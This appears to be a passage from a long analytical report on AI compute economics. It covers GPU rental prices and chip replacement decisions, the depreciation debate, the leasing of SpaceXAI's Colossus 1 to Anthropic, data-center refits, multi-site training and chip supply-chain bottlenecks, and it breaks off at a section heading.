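Suppose an owner is considering replacing H100s with B200s, and either chip would be rented out for 70% of the hours in a year. Running costs are mostly electricity and space, which grow with power, so they are about the same per kilowatt for both chips and cancel out. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs about $13 billion a year if its servers and network last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Ignoring interest, that difference implies a purchase cost for servers and network of about $31.5 billion per gigawatt, or $56,000 for each B200 with its share of the equipment. Spread over five years, this is $6,300 a year per kilowatt.

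| Per kilowatt and year | Posted medians, August 2026 | Implied prices, November 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 revenue | $16,260 (at $3.38 an hour) | $14,190 (at $2.95) |
| B200 revenue | $21,340 (at $6.22 an hour) | $32,660 (at $9.52) |
| Gain from replacing, before the purchase | $5,080 | $18,470 |
| Purchase cost of the B200s | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| Better choice | Keep the H100 | Replace it |

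At August prices, keeping H100s was slightly better than replacing them with B200s. The two options would have been equal at a B200 rent of $6.58, only 6% above the median. At the November rents, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), replacement was the better choice. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page showed the B200 at just $3.68 in April 2026. At that price, replacing H100s would have paid only if they rented for less than about $1.31, and they were earning far more.

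Part of the rise from $3.68 to $9.52 must come from differences between the indexes. The implied prices are well above other measures for Blackwell chips, and the article does not name the index it used. The August medians, which cover 69 providers, seem safer to use, though they are asking prices for short rentals, not what large customers pay on long contracts.

The calculation also assumes that rents hold for five years. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by Ornn, which sells rental price data, estimated that the hourly price on a five-year contract was 54% of the one-month price for the B200 and 60% for the H100. With those discounts applied to the August rents, the gain from replacing falls to about $1,760 per kilowatt a year, far below the purchase cost. On the November rents it falls to about $9,090, which still justifies the purchase. Ornn's prices are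 analysts' estimates, and nobody is bound to trade at them.

The rule leaves out the value of waiting. An owner who keeps H100s for another year can then buy Rubin chips, while buying B200s now commits the data center's power to them for years. The rule also applies only if the building can cool and connect the new chips, which many older halls cannot do.

A frontier developer may reasonably replace its chips at a different time than a company that rents them out would. For a company that uses its own chips, the "rent" in the formula is the value of the research or service they make possible. A developer short of power and close to finishing a model may value 60% more arithmetic per kilowatt at well above the market price, and would then replace its H100s sooner.

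### Why old chips became more expensive

For two years, H100 rents behaved as the sceptics expected. Then they rose.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | market rent |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot index |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | spot index |
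| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | completed rentals |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | implied price |

The prices up to early 2025 and the one for September 2026 come from Zeoli. The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the November price is from the same EconoTimes report as the B200 price. The rows do not form a single series. One-year contracts are cheaper than spot rentals, so the drop to $1.70 looks steeper than it was. Measures also differ on the same date. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

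GPU rents have still clearly risen. One-year contract prices rose 38% in five months, and like-for-like prices confirm the increase. Sternstein (2026), in the venture capital firm a16z's newsletter *Charts of the Week*, found that every GPU model in Ornn's data, including the A100, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. Rents for all of them were 9% to 143% above a straight line falling to zero over six years. A16z invests in AI companies, but Sternstein also notes that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below that line than above it, and that the real jump began only in April 2026.

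A shortage explains much of the rise. By early 2026 customers had rented all the GPUs available without a long contract, and they kept them even when prices rose. New chips were scarce, partly because memory and packaging were in short supply. A buyer who cannot get a B200 may pay as much for another GPU as the work is worth to them. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to the growing value of tokens.

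Shortages of power and suitable buildings also help old chips keep their value. CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps its A100s rented into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to power constraints and existing infrastructure. An old data hall that already has power, cooling and working A100s can earn money immediately, while a new one would take years to build.

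Changes in the models have also suited old chips. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Ornn's example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, with 5.1 billion parameters active at a time. Ornn estimated what a renter would pay in September 2026 to produce a million tokens at full utilization:

| Chip | Sparse model (gpt-oss-120b) | Dense model (Llama-2-70B) |
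|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.28 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.32 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.16 |

Running the sparse model was cheapest on rented A100s, cheaper even than on B200s. The B200 was the cheapest by a wide margin for the dense model. The sparse-model tests of the A100 and H100 used different software, and Ornn estimated the A100's dense-model result instead of measuring it, so small differences in the table mean little.

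Long-running agents and batch jobs also don't need fast answers, so their operators can use whichever hardware is cheapest. Customers had rented 74% of listed A100s in March and 90% in September, even though providers listed 13% more of them. Ornn does not claim that open-weight models caused this increase, and a chip shortage alone would have produced the same numbers.

#### What a glut would do

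If chips became plentiful, competition would push the rent of a new chip down toward its full cost, and nobody would pay more for an old chip than the same work would cost on a new one. Spread over five years at 70% utilization, the purchase price above comes to about $1.84 an hour for a B200. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour and uses the same figure for an H100. Scaling that up for the B200's power gives about $0.56. Adding the two costs together, a B200 would rent for roughly $2.40 an hour.

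Judged by peak arithmetic speed, an H100 should then rent for about $1.05 an hour and an A100 for about $0.33. The H100 would still easily cover its running costs, but the A100 would not, and its owners would switch it off unless sparse models or light workloads kept its rent higher. This rough scenario leaves out the memory effects that raise old chips' rents today. But the H100's rent fell to $1.70 in 2025, when supply had merely eased since 2023, which suggests that it could fall to $1.05 without an extraordinary collapse.

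Ornn's term prices also point to a decline, with steeper drops for newer chips. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years of a contract, a B200 will rent for 31% of its present monthly price, an H100 for 47%, and an A100, which has already gone through most of its price decline, for 74%.

The A100 has the longest price record available. Amazon's cloud business launched it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli calculates that the rent fell 18% a year, which means it halved about every three and a half years. The low end of the price range gives a decline of 21% a year, and the high end gives 15%. The true decline was probably a little slower, because the starting point is Amazon's list price and the end point is a market rent.

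An A100 still earns about three times its running cost. If its earnings fell 18% a year, it would cover that cost until about 2032, when it would be twelve years old. Under the replacement rule, operators will probably retire it earlier where power is short.

### The dispute over depreciation

Owners choose how many years to spread the cost of their chips over in their accounts, within limits that auditors accept. If a company buys servers for $100 billion and spreads the cost evenly over six years, it reports an expense of $16.7 billion a year. Over three years, it would report $33.3 billion a year, and its profits would be $16.7 billion lower in each of those years, though the total cost would be the same.

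Large buyers assume different useful lives for their servers. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI technology, while Meta lengthened its own from five years to five and a half, which cut its reported expenses by $2.9 billion, according to *GPU Useful Life*. Alphabet's 2024 annual report gave six years for servers, and Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 gave two to six years for computer equipment. CoreWeave uses six years, and its lenders accepted that figure with no resale value at the end.

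In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the big technology companies of stretching these schedules. He called the practice a common form of fraud and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The companies disclose the useful lives they assume, so the disagreement is about whether those lives are too long. The four largest buyers have since announced plans to spend about $670 billion in 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025. With more chips to depreciate, the same assumptions would now give a larger estimate.

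In response to him, the research firm Alpine Macro called the fears overstated, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software keeps old hardware productive for longer. But a year earlier, Nadella had said that Microsoft was spreading out its purchases so that its chips would not all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

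The rent data support the companies' view that a chip still earns money after three years. They are weaker evidence about later years, because chips were in short supply in 2026 and few H100s are more than four years old.

Zeoli accepts a six-year depreciation period but objects to charging the same amount each year. In the newsletter's example, an owner bought an H100 in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and rented it out 70% of the time at the going spot rate. After running costs, the chip earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At $2.35 an hour, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

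Half of the six-year total of $101,000 came in the first two years, and the chip had paid for itself after about 17 months. Straight-line depreciation charges the same $6,667 every year, so reported profit on this chip would fall from $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the sixth, even though the chip works exactly as before. A method that charges more in the early years would match the cash coming in much more closely, but Zeoli says that nobody in the industry uses one.

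Growth hides chips' loss of value by keeping the fleet young. When a fleet grows by half each year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger, so most are in their most profitable years. Straight-line depreciation takes up 31% of the fleet's net cash. If growth stopped, that share would rise to 40%, even if the chips and accounting rules stayed the same. Companies that look very profitable while they expand could look much less profitable as soon as they slow down.

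The example also depends on when the owner bought. Someone who paid the same $40,000 but received $2.35 an hour from the start would need three years and four months to recover the money. Owners who already had chips in 2023 earned a large premium in rent, which is one way a short lead can pay for itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga also estimated short payback periods at late-2025 prices and utilization. But they warned that short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand could create medium-term risks for the wider economy.

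#### Valuing a chip in several ways

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reconstructs Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to test how much an outsider can learn. Rajgopal chose Meta because it does not rent compute to outsiders and has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. He thinks the debate has treated three questions as one: whether the company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital. Showing that a chip still works after six years does not answer any of these questions.

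Zeoli describes four ways to value a chip and one way to measure the spending it requires. These measures can differ widely, as his example of an H100 three years after purchase shows.

- Historical cost is what the company paid, minus the depreciation so far. After three of six years, the H100 stands at $20,000.
- Value in use is what the chip will still earn inside the business. Three more years at $12,000 come to $36,000, before any discount for having to wait.
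- Exit value is what a buyer would pay today. The market for used AI chips is thin, so rents give only a hint of it.
- Replacement value is the cost of buying the same capability today. By peak arithmetic, B200s would do the H100's work for about $25,000. If a B200 really produced 30 times as many tokens, the same output would cost under $2,000.
- Maintenance spending is what the company needs to spend to keep its competitive position, an idea that Rajgopal takes from Warren Buffett.

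Measured by replacement value, the H100 has lost either 38% or more than 95% of its purchase price, depending on what counts as the same work. This makes it hard to settle how fast AI chips lose value. The higher figure overstates the loss because software has also made the H100 faster.

US accounting rules require a company to write equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the book value. At present rents, the H100 passes this test, with $36,000 in expected cash against a book value of $20,000. At the glut rent of $1.05, it would bring in about $12,000 over three years and fail. Companies apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips can keep unprofitable old ones from being written down. Rajgopal wants companies to publish information that would let investors examine each question separately.

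### Profitable chips that give no lead

A chip can earn money without contributing to an infrastructure lead. Suppose two developers each have 100 MW for servers. One filled its 100 MW with H100s and has about 78,000 H100-equivalents. The other waited for B200s and has about 127,000, or 1.6 times the compute. With the largest site doubling every seven months, the first developer is about five months behind by the calendar lag formula, though it may be making a good profit on chips it has already paid off.

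Maintenance spending comes closest, among Rajgopal's measures, to what a company needs to keep its lead. A company can stay profitable for years by running its old chips until their rental income no longer covers their costs. But to stay ahead, it has to match the growth of rivals that are buying new chips, however much its own chips still earn.

Chip aging shrinks a lead slowly as long as the leader keeps adding compute. If a developer's compute triples every year, two thirds of it is in chips less than a year old, so even a sharp loss of value in the older chips would have little effect on the total. If the developer stopped buying, rivals would overtake it by adding chips long before its own wore out. Aging becomes a serious problem when the leader's site has no spare power, because the leader can then grow only by replacing chips that still make money.

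The chips in Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data center, were still valuable enough in 2026 for Anthropic to rent all of them from SpaceXAI. They now add to the compute of one of SpaceXAI's competitors.

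## When networks and sites stop fitting the next chips

According to Bloomberg, SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1 partly because its engineers had trouble using the site for training. A data center's network, cooling or power supply can become outdated while its chips are still fairly new. A lead that depends on that site then shrinks, even if all the equipment is still running.

### What the interconnect carries

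A large model does not fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one copy takes 25 H100s, and training it takes several times as many. Developers split each copy across a group of chips and run many copies in parallel on different pieces of text.

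In each training step, the chips that share a copy of the model repeatedly pass intermediate results to each other as the text moves through the model's layers. At the end of the step, each copy has a gradient, a list of small corrections to every parameter. All the copies average their gradients and apply the same corrections, so they stay identical.

Intermediate results delay the calculation if they arrive even a few microseconds late. Gradients are large but move only once per step, so they can travel over slower links. The table gives Nvidia's speeds for its GB200 systems at the first two scales and a worked example at the third.

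| Scale | Chips joined | Speed per chip, each way | Shortest possible round trip | Main traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 0.02 microseconds | Intermediate results |
| Across a hall (200 meters) | Tens of thousands | 50 GB/s | 2 microseconds | Gradients |
| Between sites 10 miles apart | Whole campuses | 0.02 GB/s | 160 microseconds | Gradients already averaged within each site |

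The last row is for two sites with 100,000 chips each that train the trillion-parameter model together. Each site averages its own gradients and sends the 2-terabyte result to the other. If a step takes ten seconds and the engineers allow one second for the exchange, the link has to carry 16 terabits per second each way. Current equipment can do that over one pair of optical fibers. Each chip's share of the link is 2,500 times smaller than its share of the network in the hall, which is enough for gradients but far too little for intermediate results.

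Long links also need different equipment. At that speed, about 320 megabytes are in transit during one round trip over ten miles, and the equipment has to store them in case some are lost. Ordinary data-center switches have too little memory for that.

Networks can also limit growth inside a site. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI could add chips to Colossus 2 in blocks of 110,000, and that optical links and network equipment had become the main constraint.

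### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

No copy can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. The time for a step is therefore the longest time any chip needs for its share, plus the time of the slowest exchange. If n chips get equal shares, the whole cluster works as if every chip had the speed of the slowest:

effective speed = n × (speed of the slowest chip)

A cluster of 500 H100s and 500 B200s, with each B200 2.3 times as fast as an H100, has a nominal capacity of 1,650 H100-equivalents. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the B200s finish in 0.43 seconds what takes the H100s a second, and then they idle. The cluster does the work of 1,000 H100s, wasting 39% of its capacity. Replacing the remaining H100s one at a time would not speed it up until the last one was gone.

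A slow link does similar damage. Suppose each step takes 1 second of computing and 0.1 seconds of exchange. If one link drops to a quarter of its speed, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds, and the step takes 27% longer for every chip in the cluster. Engineers can avoid part of this delay by starting the next calculation during the exchange.

They can also give the faster chips more text to process, in proportion to their speed. This is hard because an H100 server joins only eight chips with its fastest links, while a GB200 rack joins 72, so the best way to split a model on one is a poor way to split it on the other. The simplest solution is to run separate jobs on each type of chip, but then the site no longer works as one big cluster.

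### Colossus 1, from record site to rental

SpaceXAI built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, then extended the site, which was then the world's largest, with whatever chips Nvidia was selling. The site had more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, when SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced the lease on May 6. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, its IT power at 340 MW and its cost at $12.9 billion.

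Five weeks later, on June 12, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had rented out the site after its own teams struggled with it. Reuters' *Spacex Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* relayed the story the same day. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds from Bloomberg's account that the site had delays on the connection to two other campuses more than ten miles away, an aging network, and several generations of chips in one place. SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

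SpaceX told investors that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It had moved its own training to Colossus 2, where it was training its next model, Grok 5, according to a passage of its filing that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The two accounts are compatible, since a site that is awkward to train on soon becomes unused. But the technical trouble cannot have been the whole reason. If every chip had received an equal share of the work, mixing chips would have wasted 17% to 20% of the site's capacity, and giving the GB200s separate work would have recovered most of that. The distance also looks manageable, because a delay of 160 microseconds is tiny compared with a training step that lasts seconds. The remaining technical obstacles are the old network equipment and the work of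 adapting the software. Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100-equivalents by mid-June, so adding Colossus 1 to a training run there would have increased the run's compute by a quarter at most. SpaceXAI may have decided that this increase was not worth the effort.

SpaceX was also renting out its new site, Colossus 2, from the start. Its first agreements with Anthropic included capacity there, and other agreements followed. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, was leasing SpaceX compute. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* (2026) described what appears to be the same deal, worth $6.3 billion, for chips at Colossus 2.

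#### The terms

The Anthropic contract grew several times within half a year, as the two companies' disclosures show.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Customer | Payment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's filing | Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all | 90 days' notice |
| June 5 | SpaceX's filing | Google | $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all | Google can leave if SpaceX misses a September 30 delivery date |
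| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Late September | Reuters, on Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus | Anthropic | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| October 26 | Anthropic's public prospectus | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, about $3.1 billion a month from December | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

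The first two rows come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) and *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Long Yue of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn relays the Reuters figure. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the wording of the June and October prospectuses.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the two deals disclosed by early June could add up to $75 billion if no customer leaves, but that their terms oblige the customers to pay only about $9 billion. Elon Musk wrote on May 28 that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had requested the short term.

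On May 29, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it should publish the Anthropic contracts, which companies must do when their business depends substantially on a contract. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them. It said that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

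The prices show how much customers will pay for compute that already exists. Anthropic's June fee works out to about $5.30 per GPU-hour for a mix of old and new chips. Google's $920 million a month bought 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, well above the $6.22 that providers were asking for a B200 in August. Google's price may cover newer chips and other services, so the comparison is rough. If SpaceX charged Anthropic the same rate for every GPU, old or new, Colossus 1 would bring in about $850 million a month and earn back its estimated cost in about 15 months, not counting electricity and staff.

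#### Stranded for one developer, useful to another

Stranded capacity is equipment or buildings that still work but no longer serve the purpose their owner bought them for. Colossus 1 was stranded as a site for training Grok, yet it was worth billions of dollars a year to Anthropic.

Anthropic could use Colossus 1 because it wanted the site mainly for inference. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026), Anthropic uses the chips to serve subscribers to Claude, its chatbot. Each copy of a model that serves customers runs on its own server or rack, so it never has to wait for a chip elsewhere in the hall. Mixing chip generations matters much less for inference, because an H100 server can handle one set of requests while a GB200 rack handles another.

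Anthropic was also unusually well prepared for a mixed fleet. Forlini describes software that the company spent years building to assign work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers. With the new capacity, Anthropic immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, on several plans, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX Gives Anthropic Access to Colossus 1*.

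Renting out chips therefore moves a lead from their owner to the company renting them. With compute doubling every six months and nothing else changing, the first lease alone would have lengthened SpaceXAI's lag behind Anthropic from about 6 months to about 13.

Since then the transfer has probably grown much larger. A payment of $3.1 billion a month would cover about 800,000 GPUs at the June price per GPU, or about 550,000 if SpaceX charged Google's price for everything it added after June. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts SpaceXAI's expected total at 1.44 million, so Anthropic may be renting about two fifths to just over half of its competitor's GPUs. This estimate is based on prices, and neither company has disclosed how many GPUs Anthropic rents.

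In return, SpaceX gets money it can spend on the next site. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, calculated in July that the Anthropic and Google leases could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than the company's total revenue in 2025. By the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter. If Bloomberg is right, a rival supplied about two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue.

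Anthropic pays a high price for this speed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at well above the cost of its long contracts. For every dollar of revenue, it spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

A lead in rented chips is also easier to lose than a lead in chips the developer owns. SpaceX can give notice in January 2027 and have the first part of its capacity back in early April. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but about $214 billion of its commitments can be terminated or depend on suppliers first finding money, buildings or permits. It expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Between those dates, Anthropic's lead over SpaceXAI partly depends on SpaceXAI choosing to keep renting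 out its capacity. The continued shortage makes the rent hard to refuse, but a developer that thought it was close to a breakthrough might refuse it anyway.

### How buildings age

Chips change about every two years, while a building and its electrical equipment should last for decades. Power per rack strains the building most. Four H100 servers in one rack draw about 41 kW, compared with 26 kW for four A100 servers. A GB200 rack draws about 130 kW, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced a rack design for 2027 that would draw 600 kW.

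Each increase affects a different part of the hall. Air can cool a 41 kW rack, with effort, but a GB200 rack needs pipes that bring liquid to the chips. Cables and circuit breakers sized to feed 41 kW to each position cannot feed 130 kW. A loaded GB200 rack also weighs about 1.4 tonnes, more than some raised floors can carry. Builders cannot avoid these limits by spreading the 72 chips over several racks, because the fast copper links within a rack work only over a few meters.

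A hall with places for 250 racks at 41 kW each, about 10 MW, shows what happens when its owner wants newer chips.

| What the owner installs | Chips | Power in use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, four per rack, as planned | 8,000 | 10.2 MW | 8,000 |
| Air-cooled B200 servers, two per rack | 4,000 | 7.2 MW | 9,200 |
| GB200 racks after a refit, 78 in all | 5,600 | 10.1 MW | 12,900 |

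Without a refit, each rack can hold only two B200 servers without exceeding its limit, so nearly 3 of the 10 MW go unused and replacing every H100 adds only 15% more compute. With a refit, the same 10 MW supports 61% more compute than the H100s gave, although more than two thirds of the rack positions stay empty.

The largest cost of a refit is often the rent lost while the hall is out of service. At August 2026 rents, with chips busy 70% of the time, the 4,000 B200s would bring in about $153 million a year, and the 5,600 GB200 chips about $214 million if they rented at the B200 price. The additional chips would cost about $18 million a year over five years, so the refit would leave the owner about $43 million a year ahead. If the refit takes six months longer than a simple swap of servers, the owner loses about $76 million in rent, which takes almost two years to recover, even before counting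 the cost of pipes, pumps and new wiring. By then, Nvidia will probably be selling a rack that needs more power than the refitted hall can supply.

An owner who can get more electricity will therefore usually build a new hall and leave the old one as it is, but for other owners a refit may be the only way to grow. Some suppliers offer a third option, which is to run inference in existing buildings. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled inference racks for buildings that telecom companies and data-center landlords already have, because new data centers take too long to build. SambaNova has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument fits the case of Colossus 1, since inference can use halls that are no longer used for frontier training.

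### Idle, cancelled and unpowered capacity

Most of the unused capacity that analysts and reporters documented in 2025 and 2026 had causes other than unsuitable racks. The bank TD Cowen tracked Microsoft's retreat from leases. Bloomberg reported on the empty buildings in Santa Clara, Reuters on the Chinese cancellations, and Morales on SpaceXAI's power plant. Epoch AI projected the schedule for Prometheus.

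| Capacity | Scale | Why it stood unused or fell through | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft leases and projects, United States and Europe | About 2 GW dropped in the six months to March 2025 | Microsoft cut back its plans | Google and Meta took over part of it, and by November 2025 Microsoft was short of powered buildings |
| Two finished buildings in Santa Clara, California | 48 MW each | The city's utility could not supply them | Both were still empty in November 2025, and the utility expected to finish its upgrades in 2028 |
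| Six of Meta's northern tents at Prometheus, Ohio | Half of the northern tents | Their gas plant does not exist yet | Epoch AI expects them to start in mid-2028 |
| SpaceXAI's additional GPUs | Part of 660,000 due in late 2026 | The full load needs another 1.2 GW of generation | The power plant was under construction in September 2026 |
| AI data centers in China | More than 100 projects cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, and many others only 20–30% in use | Too few customers, often in remote places | The government planned a national network for selling the surplus by 2028 |

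The Microsoft case shows the risk of reading too much into a cancelled lease. In early 2025, many investors took the cancellation as a sign that the industry had built too much. Nine months later, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Microsoft had also paused part of its construction at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the campus due to take the record in 2028.

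In the American cases since then, owners have usually had customers, and often the chips too, but no electricity. Their capacity is more often delayed than stranded, but a delay still shortens the owner's lead. At the pace the largest sites are growing, a twofold lead in compute is worth seven months, so a site that doubles a developer's compute but opens seven months late loses that whole lead.

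China's idle capacity had different causes. Local governments and companies with little AI experience announced hundreds of data centers in 2023 and 2024, often in western provinces with cheap land and power, expecting developers to rent them for training. But fewer Chinese companies than expected kept training their own large models, and demand moved toward inference, which customers wanted to run near big cities. Colossus 1 moved from training to inference successfully because its chips were recent and scarce, whereas many of the Chinese sites had small, mixed collections of chips that few people wanted.

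These idle chips count toward China's national compute total but contribute nothing to its frontier developers, so the compute gap between those developers and the American companies is larger than the totals suggest. But if the government's network succeeds, the Chinese developers could gain compute without buying more chips.

### Training across distant sites

A giant campus gives a developer less of an advantage if its rivals can train one model across several sites. Google did this in 2023 with Gemini Ultra, a frontier model, which it trained across several data centers with all the chips synchronized. Its engineers kept the intermediate results within each cluster of chips and sent only gradients between clusters. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, with its own fiber network so that they could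 work on the same jobs. Light takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip between them through fiber, which is short compared with a training step.

Both companies own long-distance networks that most of their competitors lack. A developer with weaker links can have its sites communicate less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo produced a model as good as one from ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example of two sites training a trillion-parameter model, that would reduce the bandwidth needed between them from 16 terabits per second to 32 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry.

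The evidence for this method comes from much smaller models. Douillard and colleagues tested models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters, still tiny by frontier standards, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart between averages. With more sites and more time between averages, more of the sites' work conflicts, so the developer needs more total compute for the same result.

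Much of a developer's work does not need one giant site. Final training runs take up only a small share of its research compute, and most experiments fit in a small part of a campus. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores for them, can also be split across sites. Remote sites can generate the attempts, which is ordinary inference, and send back little more than text. Sending each site a new 2-terabyte copy of the model every five minutes requires a link of about 53 gigabits per second.

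The largest site is thus most valuable for the few runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips working in sync, and methods for splitting those runs across sites are improving. These methods help developers such as Google that have many medium-sized sites, and anyone who can rent capacity in several places. They do much less for developers that lack chips. Even if a training run across sites wasted only a tenth of its compute, Huawei would need to link about 16 data centers the size of its Horinger site just to match Colossus 2.

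## How chip supply protects or removes a lead

A developer with too few chips gains little from better links between its sites. At most steps of the chip supply chain, one to three companies control production, and some of them need years to add capacity. A buyer that reserves their output early gets a lead that rivals cannot erase just by spending more. How long the lead lasts depends on which step limits supply, and on whether the rival is another customer of the same suppliers or a country that cannot buy from them.

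### From lithography to servers

Chip production begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light from ASML's machines. Plants wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment, most of it from ASML, according to Epoch AI.

TSMC uses these machines to make the processors. A major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years, because the owner has to install the machines and then raise the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. Epoch estimates that a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years. Construction alone takes about three years at TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add several more.

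High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies and sits next to the processor. In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years. Memory is now so scarce that even Nvidia is cutting back. Its upcoming Rubin Ultra chip was first reported to have 1 TB of memory, but later reports mentioned versions with as little as 192 GB.

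Packaging joins processor and memory on a base with thousands of fine connections. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. The company roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and planned to do so again in 2025, so packaging can grow faster than wafer production. But TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so a given packaging line will produce fewer than half as many of the largest packages in 2028 as in 2026.

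Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then assemble the servers. This step is the least concentrated and the quickest to expand, although Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its first 72-chip Blackwell racks.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Advanced chip production | TSMC, for nearly all leading accelerators | About 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4–5 years to build one |
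| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Roughly a year to convert existing lines, several years for a new plant |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Roughly 1–2 years |
| Servers | Several contract manufacturers | Months |

The first two rows are Epoch's estimates from 2025, and the others are rougher. The scarcest step in the supply chain limits total output. If the world can make processors for ten million accelerators but memory for only six million, it can make only six million accelerators, and a buyer with extra processors gains nothing from them.

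### Buying a place in the queue

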